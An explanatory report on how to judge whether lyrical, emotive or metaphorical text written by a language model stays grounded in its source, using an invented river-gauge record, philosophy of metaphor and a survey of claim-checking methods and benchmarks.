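# Does a language model stay faithful to its source when told to write in a literary, emotive or metaphorical style?

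## What does it mean for a stylised text to stay grounded?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often give a model a document or a set of figures and ask it to write a summary, a news item or a page for the public. Sometimes they also ask for a particular style, such as lyric prose, an emotional appeal or a passage built on metaphors. The model then has to write in that style and still say only what the source supports. Researchers call a text grounded, or faithful, when it keeps to its source. The open question is whether asking for literary language makes models less faithful.

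Take a small invented record. A river gauge read 1.2 m on Monday, 1.3 m on Tuesday, 1.5 m on Wednesday and 1.8 m on Thursday, and has no reading for Friday. Between Monday and Thursday the water temperature fell from 14 to 11 °C. On Wednesday 22 mm of rain fell. A plain report might run:

> The river rose from 1.2 m on Monday to 1.8 m on Thursday. The largest daily rise, 0.3 m, came between Wednesday and Thursday. Rainfall on Wednesday was 22 mm. The water cooled from 14 °C to 11 °C. There is no reading for Friday.

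Now suppose the user asks for the same report in lyrical language. The vocabulary may change, and so may the rhythm, the order of the facts and even the speaker, since the river could tell its own story. The levels and their days have to stay, along with the rain, the cooling and the hole in the record on Friday. Here is a version that manages it:

> From Monday the river climbed, a little and then a little more: 1.2 metres, 1.3, 1.5, and on Thursday 1.8. Wednesday brought 22 millimetres of rain. The water cooled as it rose, from 14 degrees down to 11. The gauge kept no record of Friday.

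More ambitious versions of the poem quickly add claims that the record doesn't support, often through words that look purely stylistic. "All week the river climbed" has a better rhythm than "from Monday to Thursday", but it includes Friday, which isn't in the record. "Swollen with Wednesday's rain" names a cause that the record doesn't establish. The record shows rain on Wednesday and a higher level on Thursday, but the river was already rising on Tuesday.

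### Grounding and factuality

A text is grounded when its source supports every claim in it. The source is the data or document the user supplied, and a claim is a single statement that could be true or false of what the source describes. Groundedness differs from factuality, because a claim is factual when it agrees with the world, whether or not the source supports it.

A summary can be factually correct without being faithful to its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries in which human readers marked the errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. Bao and colleagues count a summary of that passage as a hallucination if it calls water odourless, even though water is odourless. They note that the field uses "hallucination" both for text that world knowledge does not support and for text that does not adhere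 to its input. Their benchmark concerns only adherence to the input.

A grounded text can still be false. A summary that repeats a source's claim that water has a smell is grounded, but the claim is false. If the river gauge was faulty and the water really stood at 1.6 m on Thursday, a poem that repeats the source's figure of 1.8 m is grounded but wrong. A poem in which the river keeps rising on Friday is ungrounded even if the river did rise, because that isn't in the source.

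*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the source was by far the most common criterion, and only seven papers compared the output with outside knowledge. For 11 papers, the surveyors could not tell what the judges had checked the text against. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know which property the researchers measured. For example, an experiment that asks a warm-toned model trivia questions measures factuality, and may tell us little about whether the same model would stay faithful to a source it was given.

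A test of grounding also needs a rule for what counts as support. Under a short rule in a scoring prompt from *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the answer should reflect the background information accurately and introduce no unsupported claims. The instructions for a fact-checking model in *RankJudge* (2026) are more detailed. Paraphrases and reasonable summaries count as grounded, as do reasonable inferences that combine several statements, even if no single sentence of the source contains them. Invented details and unsupported extrapolation do not count.

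By that rule, "the river rose by 0.6 m" is grounded, although the number isn't in the record and the reader has to subtract to get it. "It rose faster each day" is also grounded, because the daily rises were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m. Extending the pattern to 2.2 m for Friday is extrapolation. Careful people will disagree about whether the claim that rain caused Thursday's level is grounded, and *RankJudge* lists cause-and-effect statements among the things to check.

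### Contradicted, unsupported, left out

"The river fell on Thursday" is a contradicted claim because the record shows it is false. "The river drowned the lower meadow" is an unsupported claim because the meadow may have flooded, but the record neither states nor implies it. Both are grounding errors. The research literature usually calls a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one, but definitions vary. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) call an addition extrinsic if the source cannot verify it, even when it is true. Their example is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that the manuscript was finished in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention. Bao and colleagues call an addition extrinsic only if it is also not factual. They label true additions benign,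 meaning that these are clearly hallucinations but are backed by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so a reader accepts or even welcomes them.

Literary prose is full of details that could be called unsupported. Almost no reader would object to "The river ran on towards the sea", even if the source never mentions a sea. A strict count would still treat the line as an error. A lenient count would accept it as general knowledge, but could also accept false claims, since this particular river might end in a lake. The strict count is more useful for testing grounding, so this report calls a claim unsupported whenever the source gives no basis for it, even if it is true. How much harm the claim does is a separate judgement.

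Even specialists find it hard to apply these boundaries consistently. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label 660 summaries. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.75 for telling clean summaries from plainly bad ones, but fell to 0.58 when benign additions counted as clean and "questionable" was a separate category. Before the annotators met to discuss their differences, it was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues had picked these summaries because automatic detectors disagreed about them, so agreement was lower than it would be for an ordinary batch. However, the summaries were not poems, which might be harder to label.

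A text can also go wrong by leaving things out. "The river rose" is grounded but leaves out nearly everything in the source. Omission is not a grounding error, because it adds no unsupported claims, but it can mislead. Anyone who lives by the river would want to know that the gauge went blank after the 1.8 m reading. In some settings, evaluators do count omissions. Schmidtová and colleagues quote a clinical definition that covers both missing and incorrect information, where either could lead to errors in treatment after a patient leaves hospital. Scoring poems on grounding alone also rewards vagueness, because a text that makes very few claims is unlikely to get one wrong.

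### Does a request for poetry permit invention?

If a user asks for a poem about a river and the model adds a drowned meadow, the model may have made a mistake or done exactly what the user wanted. Alansari and Luqman call this a gray zone, since people can value made-up output in creative writing. They suggest that creativity is deliberate and serves a goal, whereas neither the designer nor the user typically intends a hallucination. They add that creativity does not in itself violate accuracy. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a user who writes "make it lyrical" hasn't said whether they want invented details.

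The Model Spec is OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models not to mislead users, developers or third parties. Only explicit instructions can override this default. In one worked example, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. The approved response supplies them, with the comment that this is not lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

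Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, from performative ones, which both speakers know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude doesn't violate them by writing a persuasive essay on request or playing a role.

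Both passages offer some guidance on river poems, though neither is about them. "Make it lyrical" doesn't explicitly ask the model to make anything up, so under OpenAI's rule the duty not to mislead still applies. The comment on the satire example suggests the opposite, because it relies on what the user expects, and many people expect no facts from a poem. Anthropic's distinction has a further problem, which is that it considers only two speakers, whereas OpenAI's rule also mentions third parties. The council officer who ordered the poem may know that the meadow is invented, while the residents who read it on the council's website do not.

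OpenAI also counts it as a lie to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and Anthropic lists selective emphasis and misleading implicature among the ways to create a false impression. A poem that ends on Thursday's high water and never mentions the missing Friday could fit either description, even if the source supports every claim in it.

### A poem inspired by data, or a report in poetic language

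Much of this difficulty goes away once the user says whether they want a poem inspired by the data or a report in poetic language. The poem can depart from the data, but the report has to stay faithful to it because readers may rely on it.

*Nobody Told Me Rivers Dream*, an installation by the London design studio Superflux, has three sensor objects designed for the banks of the Thames that capture birdsong, tidal flow and atmospheric conditions. Critical Playground's *Nobody Told Me Rivers Dream* describes a generative AI process that turns this data into poetic, reflective outputs rather than analytical ones. The studio's own page, Superflux's *Nobody Told Me Rivers Dream*, adds that the models were trained on folklore and indigenous ecological wisdom as well as scientific information. The installation is not meant to give visitors practical data such as tide times.

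Superflux's earlier river project, *The Ecological Intelligence Agency* (2023), is harder to classify. Two UK government teams, Policy Lab and Defra Futures, commissioned it. The designers prompted a language model with references to the ballads of the English Romantics, free verse and London spoken word, and had it speak as the River Roding. Its inputs ranged from ecological data to local people's social media posts, and its subjects included forever chemicals, sewage and flooding. The project was used to start discussion at a forum of more than 80 people, including policymakers and regulators. Explaining the motive in *If A River Could Speak…*, Jon Ardern of Superflux told the journalist Puttkamer (2025) that there is plenty of raw data on how bad river pollution is, but the data "don't lead to change".

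Superflux wanted to make scientific evidence meaningful through poetry and keep the output traceable to that evidence, which is close to what a report does. It also called the project a speculative proposal and said it did not represent government policy, so holding the verses to the standard of a flood bulletin would be unfair. Still, a regulator who hears verses in which the river laments its sewage will probably assume the sewage is real.

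Bissell, Harrison and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *Sensorium Arc*, that their installation combines scientific accuracy with poetic narration. Visitors whisper into a shell and a model answers as the ocean. For each answer, the model receives the visitor's question, a description of the map or video on display, and two paragraphs from a store of texts that includes essays, manifestos and a poetic dialogue with the Mediterranean. An answer could therefore be faithful to everything the model received and still be based on a manifesto rather than on measurements. The paper reports no test of whether the answers agree with the data, and the planned user studies concern retention, empathy and changes in behaviour.

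From here on, we assume that a model asked for a report in poetic language must still be faithful to its source, so it may not make any claim that a plain version would not be allowed to make. (What a figurative sentence claims is a separate question.) Without this assumption, an error rate for stylised texts would not distinguish mistakes from artistic licence.

The assumption also fits settings where faithfulness has practical consequences. A hospital may want warmer language in its discharge leaflets, a newspaper may want a more colourful feature, and an environment agency may want people to read its river levels. Their readers all expect the text to be factual. Someone deciding whether to move a car off the riverside on Friday night needs to know that the last reading was taken on Thursday.

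### Three ways to give a model a style

A user can ask for a style, and developers and researchers can also use system prompts, fine-tuning or steering. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's request. The ocean persona came partly from one, and Bissell and colleagues found that prompt the most difficult to get right. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand passages of lyric prose, after which the model tends to write that way without being told. In steering, a researcher pushes the output towards a style as the model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to each word.

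The method used to make a model write in a style affects how to interpret its failures to stay grounded. Instructions such as "speak as a poet" in a system prompt or "make it lyrical" in a request are ambiguous, and a model may treat them as permission to invent. Steering vectors and fine-tuning don't require an instruction that the model could misread, although fine-tuning on a training set full of poems may itself teach a model to embellish.

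## What does a metaphor claim about the data?

If a model writes "the river grieved", the sentence is literally false, because rivers cannot grieve. A checker (the person, program or model that decides whether the source supports a claim) could mark it as an error, skip it as decoration, or work out what readers would understand from it about the water. The right choice depends on what a metaphor means, which philosophers of language have disputed for decades.

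### Davidson: no second meaning

*What Metaphors Mean* (Davidson, 1978) argues that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. On Davidson's view, metaphor is a use of language, like hinting or lying. The writer uses a sentence that is usually obviously false to get readers to notice a likeness they might have missed. Davidson thought this noticing was real and valuable, but he denied that the sentence carries what readers notice as a coded message.

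He had several arguments against the idea that a metaphor contains a second meaning. If "face" in "the face of the waters" took on a wider meaning that covers water, then waters would literally have faces, and the phrase would no longer be a metaphor. Another argument concerns dead metaphors such as "he was burned up", which now means only that he was very angry. When the phrase was alive, people would have pictured fire in the eyes or smoke coming out of the ears. If it had contained a second meaning then, the dead phrase should have kept that meaning, and it didn't.

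Davidson also compared metaphors with similes. "Tolstoy was like an infant" states a likeness and leaves readers to work out which likeness matters. Critics don't usually suppose that a simile has a hidden meaning, although it prompts much the same thoughts as "Tolstoy was an infant", so Davidson argued that the metaphor doesn't need one either. Finally, anyone who tries to spell out what a metaphor brings to mind finds that the list never ends. Davidson thought this was because much of what we notice isn't a statement. For example, someone who sees the duck in the well-known drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit hasn't learned a fact that a sentence could express.

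The obvious objection is that some metaphors seem to convey something quite definite. Stainton (2003), in *Speaker Meaning and Davidson on Metaphor*, defends Davidson against critics he considers too hasty, but even he suspects that Davidson overgeneralised. Scholars also disagree about how radical the theory is. Elisabeth Camp, in *Davidson on Metaphor*, reads most of it as non-cognitivism, the view that a speaker doesn't mean any further statement by a metaphor. Malik (2023), in *Elizabeth Camp's Misreading of Davidson's Theory of Metaphor*, rejects that reading. Davidson did allow that the thoughts a metaphor inspires can be true or false, and that "You are a pig" can be an insult and therefore an assertion.

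A checker who looked only at literal meaning would have to fail nearly every metaphor. Exempting metaphors would be worse, because a model could then get any falsehood past the checker by phrasing it as a metaphor. Davidson noticed a similar problem with people, since someone who lies by saying "Lattimore's a Communist" can always claim afterwards that it was a metaphor. His theory does let a checker examine the thoughts that a metaphor prompts, but he says there is no end to them.

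### Searle: the speaker means something else

Searle, in *Metaphor* (1979), agreed that the words keep their literal meaning but thought the speaker means something further. In the simplest case, a speaker says "S is P" and means "S is R". Someone who says "Sally is a block of ice" means that Sally is extremely unemotional and unresponsive. The metaphorical assertion is true if and only if that paraphrase is true. This account is far more useful to a checker, who can write down the paraphrase and compare it with the source.

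The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* describes Searle's account of how a hearer gets from P to R, which builds on the work of Paul Grice. It uses Grice's example, "you're the cream in my coffee". Nobody could sincerely assert this literally, so the hearer, assuming that the speaker is being cooperative, looks for something else they could mean, perhaps that the other person is a comfort who has become a necessity.

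The weak point in Grice's explanation is that it appears to need a single message that reliably comes to mind, and the hearer may find several. Searle conceded that paraphrases always seem to lose something, that "Juliet is the sun" has an open-ended range of them, and that "the ship ploughed the sea" may have no simple literal paraphrase, though nobody finds it obscure.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson tried to address this with relevance theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. An utterance implies some things strongly, so the speaker can expect any competent listener to pick them up, and other things only weakly, depending on the listener. The speaker is most responsible for the strong implications, and less responsible the further listeners go on their own.

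Searle defined metaphorical meaning by what the speaker intends. When a language model writes the poem, it's unclear whose intentions would count, or whether the model has any. But readers draw conclusions from a line in much the same way whoever wrote it, so a checker can work from what readers would conclude.

### Metaphor as a way of asserting

Camp accepts that a metaphor can give us a new perspective on its subject. Anyone who adopts Romeo's perspective will dwell on Juliet's beauty, her uniqueness and the warmth she brings him. Camp argues that speakers also use metaphors to make claims, a view Merrie Bergmann had defended in *Metaphorical Assertions* (1982).

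The best evidence that metaphors assert something comes from the way people argue over them. Bezuidenhout imagines colleagues discussing whether Bill should chair their department. One calls him a bulldozer, another agrees, and a third objects that he is basically insecure underneath. They appear to be disagreeing about something the first speaker asserted, and Bezuidenhout quotes Josef Stern's remark that the burden of argument falls on those who deny this. Kwesi's *An Inferential Articulation of Metaphorical Assertions* also treats metaphors as assertions, from which people draw inferences as they do from ordinary ones. If Bill is a bulldozer, listeners can infer that he will probably stand up to the administration, but not that he is a machine.

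Davidson's followers Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone reply by comparing metaphors with jokes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A joke succeeds by getting people to enjoy something together, which adding a statement to what everyone in the conversation accepts wouldn't do. Similarly, a metaphor gets people to explore a comparison together. On this account, the colleague who objects is disputing a thought about Bill that the comparison prompted but the first speaker never strictly asserted.

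This reply may be philosophically right, but it makes little difference to a checker, because facts about Bill would settle the disagreement either way.

### A rule for checkers

In a factual text, a figurative sentence is a grounding error if a reasonable reader would take from it a claim about the subject that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Being literally false is not enough to make it an error. A checker can apply this working rule without deciding whether the claim came from the sentence, the speaker or the reader's own imagination.

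To apply the rule, the checker writes a literal paraphrase of what the sentence conveys about its subject, splits it into single claims, and compares each with the source, as for plain prose. Sperber and Wilson's distinction helps the checker decide how much meaning to attribute to the sentence. The checker should hold the text to what nearly every reader would take from it, and label fainter suggestions, which only some readers will get, as open to dispute.

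"Reasonable reader" is a vague standard, but literal prose depends on a reasonable reader too. Searle points out that we can correctly call a woman tall and a giraffe short even when the giraffe is taller, because we silently compare each with its own kind. Even "The river was high on Thursday", which contains no bold metaphor, depends on what counts as high for that river.

The checker also has to work out which words are figurative. Philosophers call the part of a sentence that readers reinterpret the "focus" of the metaphor, and the rest its "frame". In "the river galloped past on Thursday", "galloped" is the focus, while "Thursday" belongs to the frame and is literal. Poetic licence applies only to the focus, but a whole line can sound so literary that a checker forgets to verify the date.

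A dictionary can't settle what a metaphorical word conveys. Wilson and Carston (2008), in *Metaphor and the 'Emergent Property' Problem*, discuss "Robert is a bulldozer", which may attribute single-mindedness to Robert, although people don't standardly associate that property with bulldozers. According to Leezenberg (2018), in *Metaphor, Minimalism, and Semantic Generality*, a metaphor asserts a property along a dimension that the context presupposes. For example, a river that "grows" is getting higher in a bulletin about water levels, but might be getting longer in an article about a restored waterway.

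### Three sentences about the river

In the invented river record, the level rose from 1.2 m on Monday to 1.8 m on Thursday, and Friday has no reading.

In "The river climbed all week", "climbed" is what Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, call a lexicalised metaphor, one people use simply because it's the usual way to say something, as in "I fell in love". It means that the level rose, which the record supports from Monday to Thursday. "All week" is part of the literal frame, so it needs support from the record too, and the missing Friday reading leaves it unsupported.

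Plain writing also contains worn metaphors like this one. Lycan thinks virtually every sentence people produce contains some important figurative element, and even in a dry report we read that the temperature fell. A checker who questions "climbed" in the poem but accepts "fell" in the report will find a difference between the two texts that is unrelated to how well each is grounded in its source.

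**"It doubled its strength by Thursday."** In a report about levels, most readers would probably take strength to mean height. Thursday's level was 1.5 times Monday's, so the record contradicts the claim. Strength could also mean the water's flow or force, but the record doesn't cover either, so the claim would be unsupported. The writer may have meant the daily rise, but that tripled, from 0.1 m to 0.3 m. The checker can't be sure which meaning was intended, but can still record a grounding error because the claim fails on every plausible reading.

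**"Grieving after the storm, it tore at its banks."** This sentence packs in more claims than the others:

- *There was a storm.* The record shows 22 mm of rain and nothing about wind or thunder. Some readers would call that a storm, so the word is open to dispute.
- *The water damaged its banks.* Tearing is something a mourner might do to their clothes, and it's also what a fast river does to earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a phrase that works both literally and figuratively a twice-apt metaphor. Since many readers would picture real erosion, the claim is unsupported.
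- *The storm caused the river's behaviour.* The record doesn't establish this, but the sentence only hints at it. Whether the hint is strong enough to count is open to dispute.
- *The river felt grief.* No reader would believe this, so its literal falsehood is not an error. What else "grieving" might convey is a harder question.

### Types of error

Errors in figurative sentences can be sorted by the aspect of the source they get wrong. The lines below are all invented.

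| Type | Figurative line | What a reader would take from it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | "By Thursday the river had lain down again" | The level had fallen | Contradicted: Thursday's reading was the highest |
| Magnitude | "It doubled its strength by Thursday" | The level, or the flow, had doubled | Contradicted for level, unsupported for flow |
| Cause | "Wednesday's rain woke the river" | The rise began with the rain | Contradicted: the river was already higher on Tuesday |
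| Agency or feeling | "The river went hunting for the town" | The water was threatening the town | Unsupported |
| Certainty | "On Friday it climbed on, unseen" | The river is known to have risen on Friday | Unsupported: there is no reading |
| Added detail | "Willows bowed as it passed" | Willows grow on the bank | Unsupported |

Two metaphors of the same type can get different verdicts. "Woke" implies that the rise began on Wednesday, which the record contradicts, whereas "swollen with Wednesday's rain" is only unsupported.

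Errors of certainty are easy to miss because the line may contain no wrong fact. If a forecaster wrote that the river might reach two metres and the model wrote "the river is coming for the two-metre mark", the model would have kept the right number but removed the doubt. Figurative language can also keep the doubt. "Friday kept the river to itself" accurately conveys that nobody knows what happened.

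Researchers have drawn up similar lists for other kinds of text. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) mentions FRANK, a benchmark with seven error types, including wrong relations, wrong entities and material from outside the article. The river list covers cause, feeling and certainty in more detail, and a figure of speech can change any of these with a single verb. The list comes from working through examples, so we can't tell from it which errors models make most often.

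### When is a feeling a claim?

Reimer and Camp note in *Metaphor* that the logical positivists, who tied meaning to verification, denied metaphors any cognitive content because they seemed to lack verification conditions. This is hard to accept for all metaphors, since we know roughly what would count for or against calling Bill a bulldozer. It is more plausible for "the river grieved", because no measurement could confirm or refute the river's grief, and the line may only express a mood.

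Now suppose the source is a hospital chart that records a pulse of 110 and three calls to the nurse overnight, and the model writes "fear kept him company until morning". This is also figurative, but it claims that the patient was afraid, which a nurse could have checked by asking him. The chart doesn't support that claim, since pain or fever could explain both the pulse and the calls.

Many lines fall between those about a river, which can't have feelings, and those about a patient, who can. "The town held its breath on Friday" is literally about a town, but readers will conclude that the residents were anxious. "The angry river" usually makes the physical claim that the water was rough. The useful test is to ask who or what could have the feeling, and whether any observation could bear on it. If a person could have it, the source has to support it. If the line attributes it only to something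 like a river, the checker should look for an implied physical claim and treat the rest as expression.

A metaphor that expresses a feeling can still mislead. Michelli and colleagues sort metaphors into nine categories by the intention behind them. One category, persuasiveness, covers metaphors that slant their subject without arguing for the slant, as when a reviewer calls a first novel "slender and anaemic". "Grieving" slants the week in this way by suggesting that something was lost. Most people would take the word to express only sadness in a lyrical piece about a midweek rise of 0.6 m, but in a bulletin issued after a flood they might reasonably conclude that someone had died.

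A checker can put lines with doubtful feelings in a separate category and report the error rate with and without them. Counting every such line as an error would fail nearly all lyrical prose, while ignoring them all would miss real insinuations.

### Beyond supported and unsupported

Sarkar and colleagues object to yes-or-no verdicts for a different reason. A source can support a claim in several ways, and some deserve more scrutiny than others. They propose that a checker name the relation between a statement and a source document. Their candidates are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on additional assumptions.

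They asked four commercial AI systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company, Acme, whose report gave total revenue of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which implicitly equates revenue with total revenue. An ordinary checker would pass all four. If the user asks whether Acme is doing well, no single line of the report contains the answer, and the model first has to interpret "well".

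The river lines divide the same way. "1.8 metres" is quotation and "the river climbed" is paraphrase. "It stood half as high again by Thursday" is deduction, since 1.8 divided by 1.2 is 1.5. "A river in no mood to stop" would be induction, because it projects three daily rises into the future.

A reader who takes strength to mean flow could defend "It doubled its strength", but only with a formula and several assumptions that the record doesn't supply. By Manning's equation, which engineers use for open channels, the flow in a wide channel grows roughly as the depth to the power of 5/3. If the gauge measures the full depth, and the slope and roughness of the channel stay the same, a rise from 1.2 to 1.8 m multiplies the flow by about 1.97.

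Sarkar and colleagues have only proposed this taxonomy. They haven't yet built it in full or tested it, and their examples are literal. They say it will succeed only if trained annotators can tell the categories apart and the distinctions are useful to readers. They also recognise that it's often unclear what counts as a single statement, which is a serious problem for a sentence as crowded as the one about grief.

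They also worry that support based on assumptions could include everything, because almost any inference can be said to need an unstated premise. Metaphor makes this worse, since someone could justify even "grieving" by assuming that rain stands for tears. Anyone counting errors must therefore decide in advance which kinds of support are enough. Quotation, paraphrase and deduction are safe choices. When a claim rests on an assumption, the checker can record it beside the verdict so that someone who knows the river can judge whether the assumption is true.

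## How is a stylised text checked against its source?

To check a lyrical text against its source, a checker first has to restate its figures of speech as literal claims about the subject, a step that a plain summary doesn't need. For both kinds of text, the checker then separates the individual claims, looks each one up in the source, and counts those the source doesn't support.

The invented passage below describes the same river record. The river stood at 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 m from Monday to Thursday, and there was no reading on Friday. The water cooled from 14 to 11 °C, and 22 mm of rain fell on Wednesday.

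> From Monday's 1.2 metres the river shouldered its way to 1.8 by Thursday, hoarding its warmth as it went. Wednesday spilled 22 millimetres of rain, and the river answered with its longest stride. Friday left the page blank, though herons kept the watch. O river, what is a number to you?

### From four sentences to eight claims

The checker splits the passage into sentences and adds the details each one needs to be understood on its own. For example, the checker has to replace "as it went" with "between Monday and Thursday", because a claim about warmth with no dates can't be compared with a dated record.

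Next, the checker sets aside anything that makes no claim, such as the last sentence of the passage, which is pure expression. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar step in some of the prompts Google researchers tried out for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark covered later in this section. Those prompts have a separate label for sentences that need no factual support, such as opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. Grammar is only a rough guide to which sentences make claims, though. "What but rain could have lifted it?" is a question, but it implies a cause. A single sentence can also mix a claim with pure expression, so it's safer to sort clauses than whole sentences.

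The checker then writes a literal paraphrase of each figure. "Shouldered its way" means the level rose, "longest stride" means the largest daily rise, and "left the page blank" means there is no reading. Ideally, whoever writes the paraphrase hasn't seen the record. Someone who knows that the water cooled may be tempted to interpret "hoarding its warmth" to make it fit, for example as the river cooling slowly.

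Splitting the paraphrase into single claims takes some judgement because there is no natural unit. The first sentence gives two levels, and the rise between them could count as another claim. The table below omits any claim that follows from those already listed, so it leaves out the rise.

Finally, the checker looks for the part of the record that supports or contradicts each claim. The strictest FACTS prompt allows the labels "supported" and "contradictory" only when an excerpt from the source is indisputable evidence for that label, and all other claims count as unsupported. Checking the claim about the largest daily rise requires subtraction, but a claim that can be deduced from the source still counts as supported.

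| Sentence | Literal paraphrase | Single claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "From Monday's 1.2 metres…" | The level rose from 1.2 m on Monday to 1.8 m on Thursday, and the water stayed warm | The level was 1.2 m on Monday | Supported |
| | | The level was 1.8 m on Thursday | Supported |
| | | The water did not cool between Monday and Thursday | Contradicted: it went from 14 to 11 °C |
| 2. "Wednesday spilled…" | 22 mm of rain fell on Wednesday and caused the largest daily rise | 22 mm of rain fell on Wednesday | Supported |
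| | | The largest daily rise came between Wednesday and Thursday | Supported |
| | | The rain caused that rise | Unsupported, but open to dispute |
| 3. "Friday left…" | There is no reading for Friday, and there were herons at the river | There is no reading for Friday | Supported |
| | | There were herons at the river on Friday | Unsupported |
| 4. "O river…" | None | None | Not checkable |

The error rate is the number of contradicted and unsupported claims divided by the number of checkable claims. Here it is (1 + 2) / 8, or 37.5%. The last sentence, which addresses the river, is not counted in either number. If the checker counted it as a supported claim, a model could lower its error rate by adding more lines like it.

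### One disputed verb

"The river answered" may or may not mean that the rain caused the rise. If the checker decides that it does, and that the record doesn't establish a cause, the error rate is 37.5%.

Another checker might accept the causal claim as a reasonable inference, because the largest rise in the record came straight after the rain. The rate would then be 2/8, or 25%. A third might read "answered" as meaning only "came next", so there would be no causal claim to count and the rate would be 2/7, or about 29%.

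The rule for labelling verbs like "answered" can bias a comparison between styled and plain texts, because such verbs are common in lyrical prose and rare in plain reports. If each of a hundred lyrical passages had eight claims, one of which depended on such a verb, the choice between "unsupported" and "supported" would change the average by 12.5 percentage points. Adding more passages wouldn't fix this, because the choice shifts every score in the same direction. The practical answer is to settle the rule before labelling begins and to report the rate both ways.

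The result also depends on the unit of counting. On the strict reading, all three sentences that make claims contain an error, so the error rate per sentence is 100%. If the unit is the whole text, the passage fails whether it contains one error or eight.

### FActScore, MiniCheck and their successors

Claim-by-claim checking of this kind became widespread after Min and colleagues published *FActScore* in 2023. They had language models write short biographies, broke these into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A text's score is the share of its facts that are supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. The river passage scores 5/8, or 62.5%, by the same calculation.

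FActScore checked the models' text against Wikipedia, which they were not writing from, so it came closer to measuring factuality than grounding. A researcher can measure grounding with the same method by replacing Wikipedia with the river record. A bigger obstacle for poems is that FActScore was designed for biographies, which Min and colleagues chose partly because they are objective and specific in a way that lyrical prose often isn't.

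Later work addressed some of these limits. In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei and colleagues checked facts with Google searches instead of Wikipedia alone, and added a measure that also counts the supported facts in a response, so that a short, vague answer no longer scores well. In *VeriScore* (2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that the earlier methods treat every claim as verifiable, which doesn't suit most kinds of writing. Their method extracts only verifiable claims, much like setting aside the line about what a number is to a river.

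Cost was another problem, because checking every claim in a long text takes many calls to a large model. For *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained much smaller models to judge whether a document supports a sentence. They used GPT-4 to make training examples designed to teach the models to check each fact in a sentence and to combine evidence from several places in the document. They reported that their best model, which has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

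MiniCheck's yes-or-no output is enough to calculate an error rate, but it doesn't distinguish the warm water, which the record contradicts, from the herons, which aren't in the record.

### Which tool catches which error

The simplest check is exact matching, in which a program pulls out every number, date and name in the text and looks for each one in the source. It would catch a poem that put the river at 1.9 metres or called it the Severn. It would miss all three errors in the passage above, because they are in the words "hoarding", "answered" and "herons", and every figure and day matches the record. It can also flag a correct statement such as "six-tenths of a metre higher", because 0.6 comes from a subtraction and isn't in the record. Unless the program checks which day goes with which number, it will also miss the mismatch in "1.8 metres on Monday".

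Entailment models go further by estimating whether a source entails a claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is. MiniCheck's models are of this kind. Many older ones label each claim as entailed, contradicted or neither, which correspond to the labels in the table. Entailment models can catch errors of direction and added details that checking numbers would miss. For example, "The water did not cool" contradicts a record of cooling, and a claim about herons is not entailed by a record that doesn't mention them. The models work best on claims in plain words, so someone still has to paraphrase the stylised text first. They have more difficulty with claims that depend on arithmetic and with tables, which may first have to be turned into sentences.

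A language-model judge is a large general model given written instructions for checking. It can carry out the whole procedure, including the paraphrase, and give reasons for its labels. The instructions can describe any kind of error, so it can also check for unsupported causes, feelings attributed to people, and forecasts restated as facts.

When a language model does the checking, its results depend heavily on the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on responses that people had already labelled. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole response, it passed 94% of the responses that people had marked as not fully grounded. Under a strict prompt that made it label each sentence and quote the evidence, it passed only 32% of them, but it also wrongly failed 17% of the fully grounded responses, up from 1%. A looser prompt that had it label each sentence without asking for evidence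 still passed 87% of the responses that were not fully grounded, so labelling each sentence was not enough by itself.

People are the last resort for checking a text, but they are probably the best judges of a word like "answered", because what matters is how readers would understand it. Typically two people label each claim independently and a third settles their disagreements. This is slow and expensive, and FaithBench found that specialists disagree even about plain summaries.

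The tools work well together. A program can match figures in every text, a judge can label every claim, and people can settle the disputes. People should also read a random sample of the claims the programs passed, since otherwise nobody will find the errors the programs miss.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (December 2024) is one of the best-known tests of whether models keep to a document. It has 1,719 examples, of which 860 are public and the other 859 are kept private so that developers can't train on them. Each example contains a document of up to about 20,000 words, a user request, and a system prompt telling the model to answer only from the document. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. More than half of the requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarise them.

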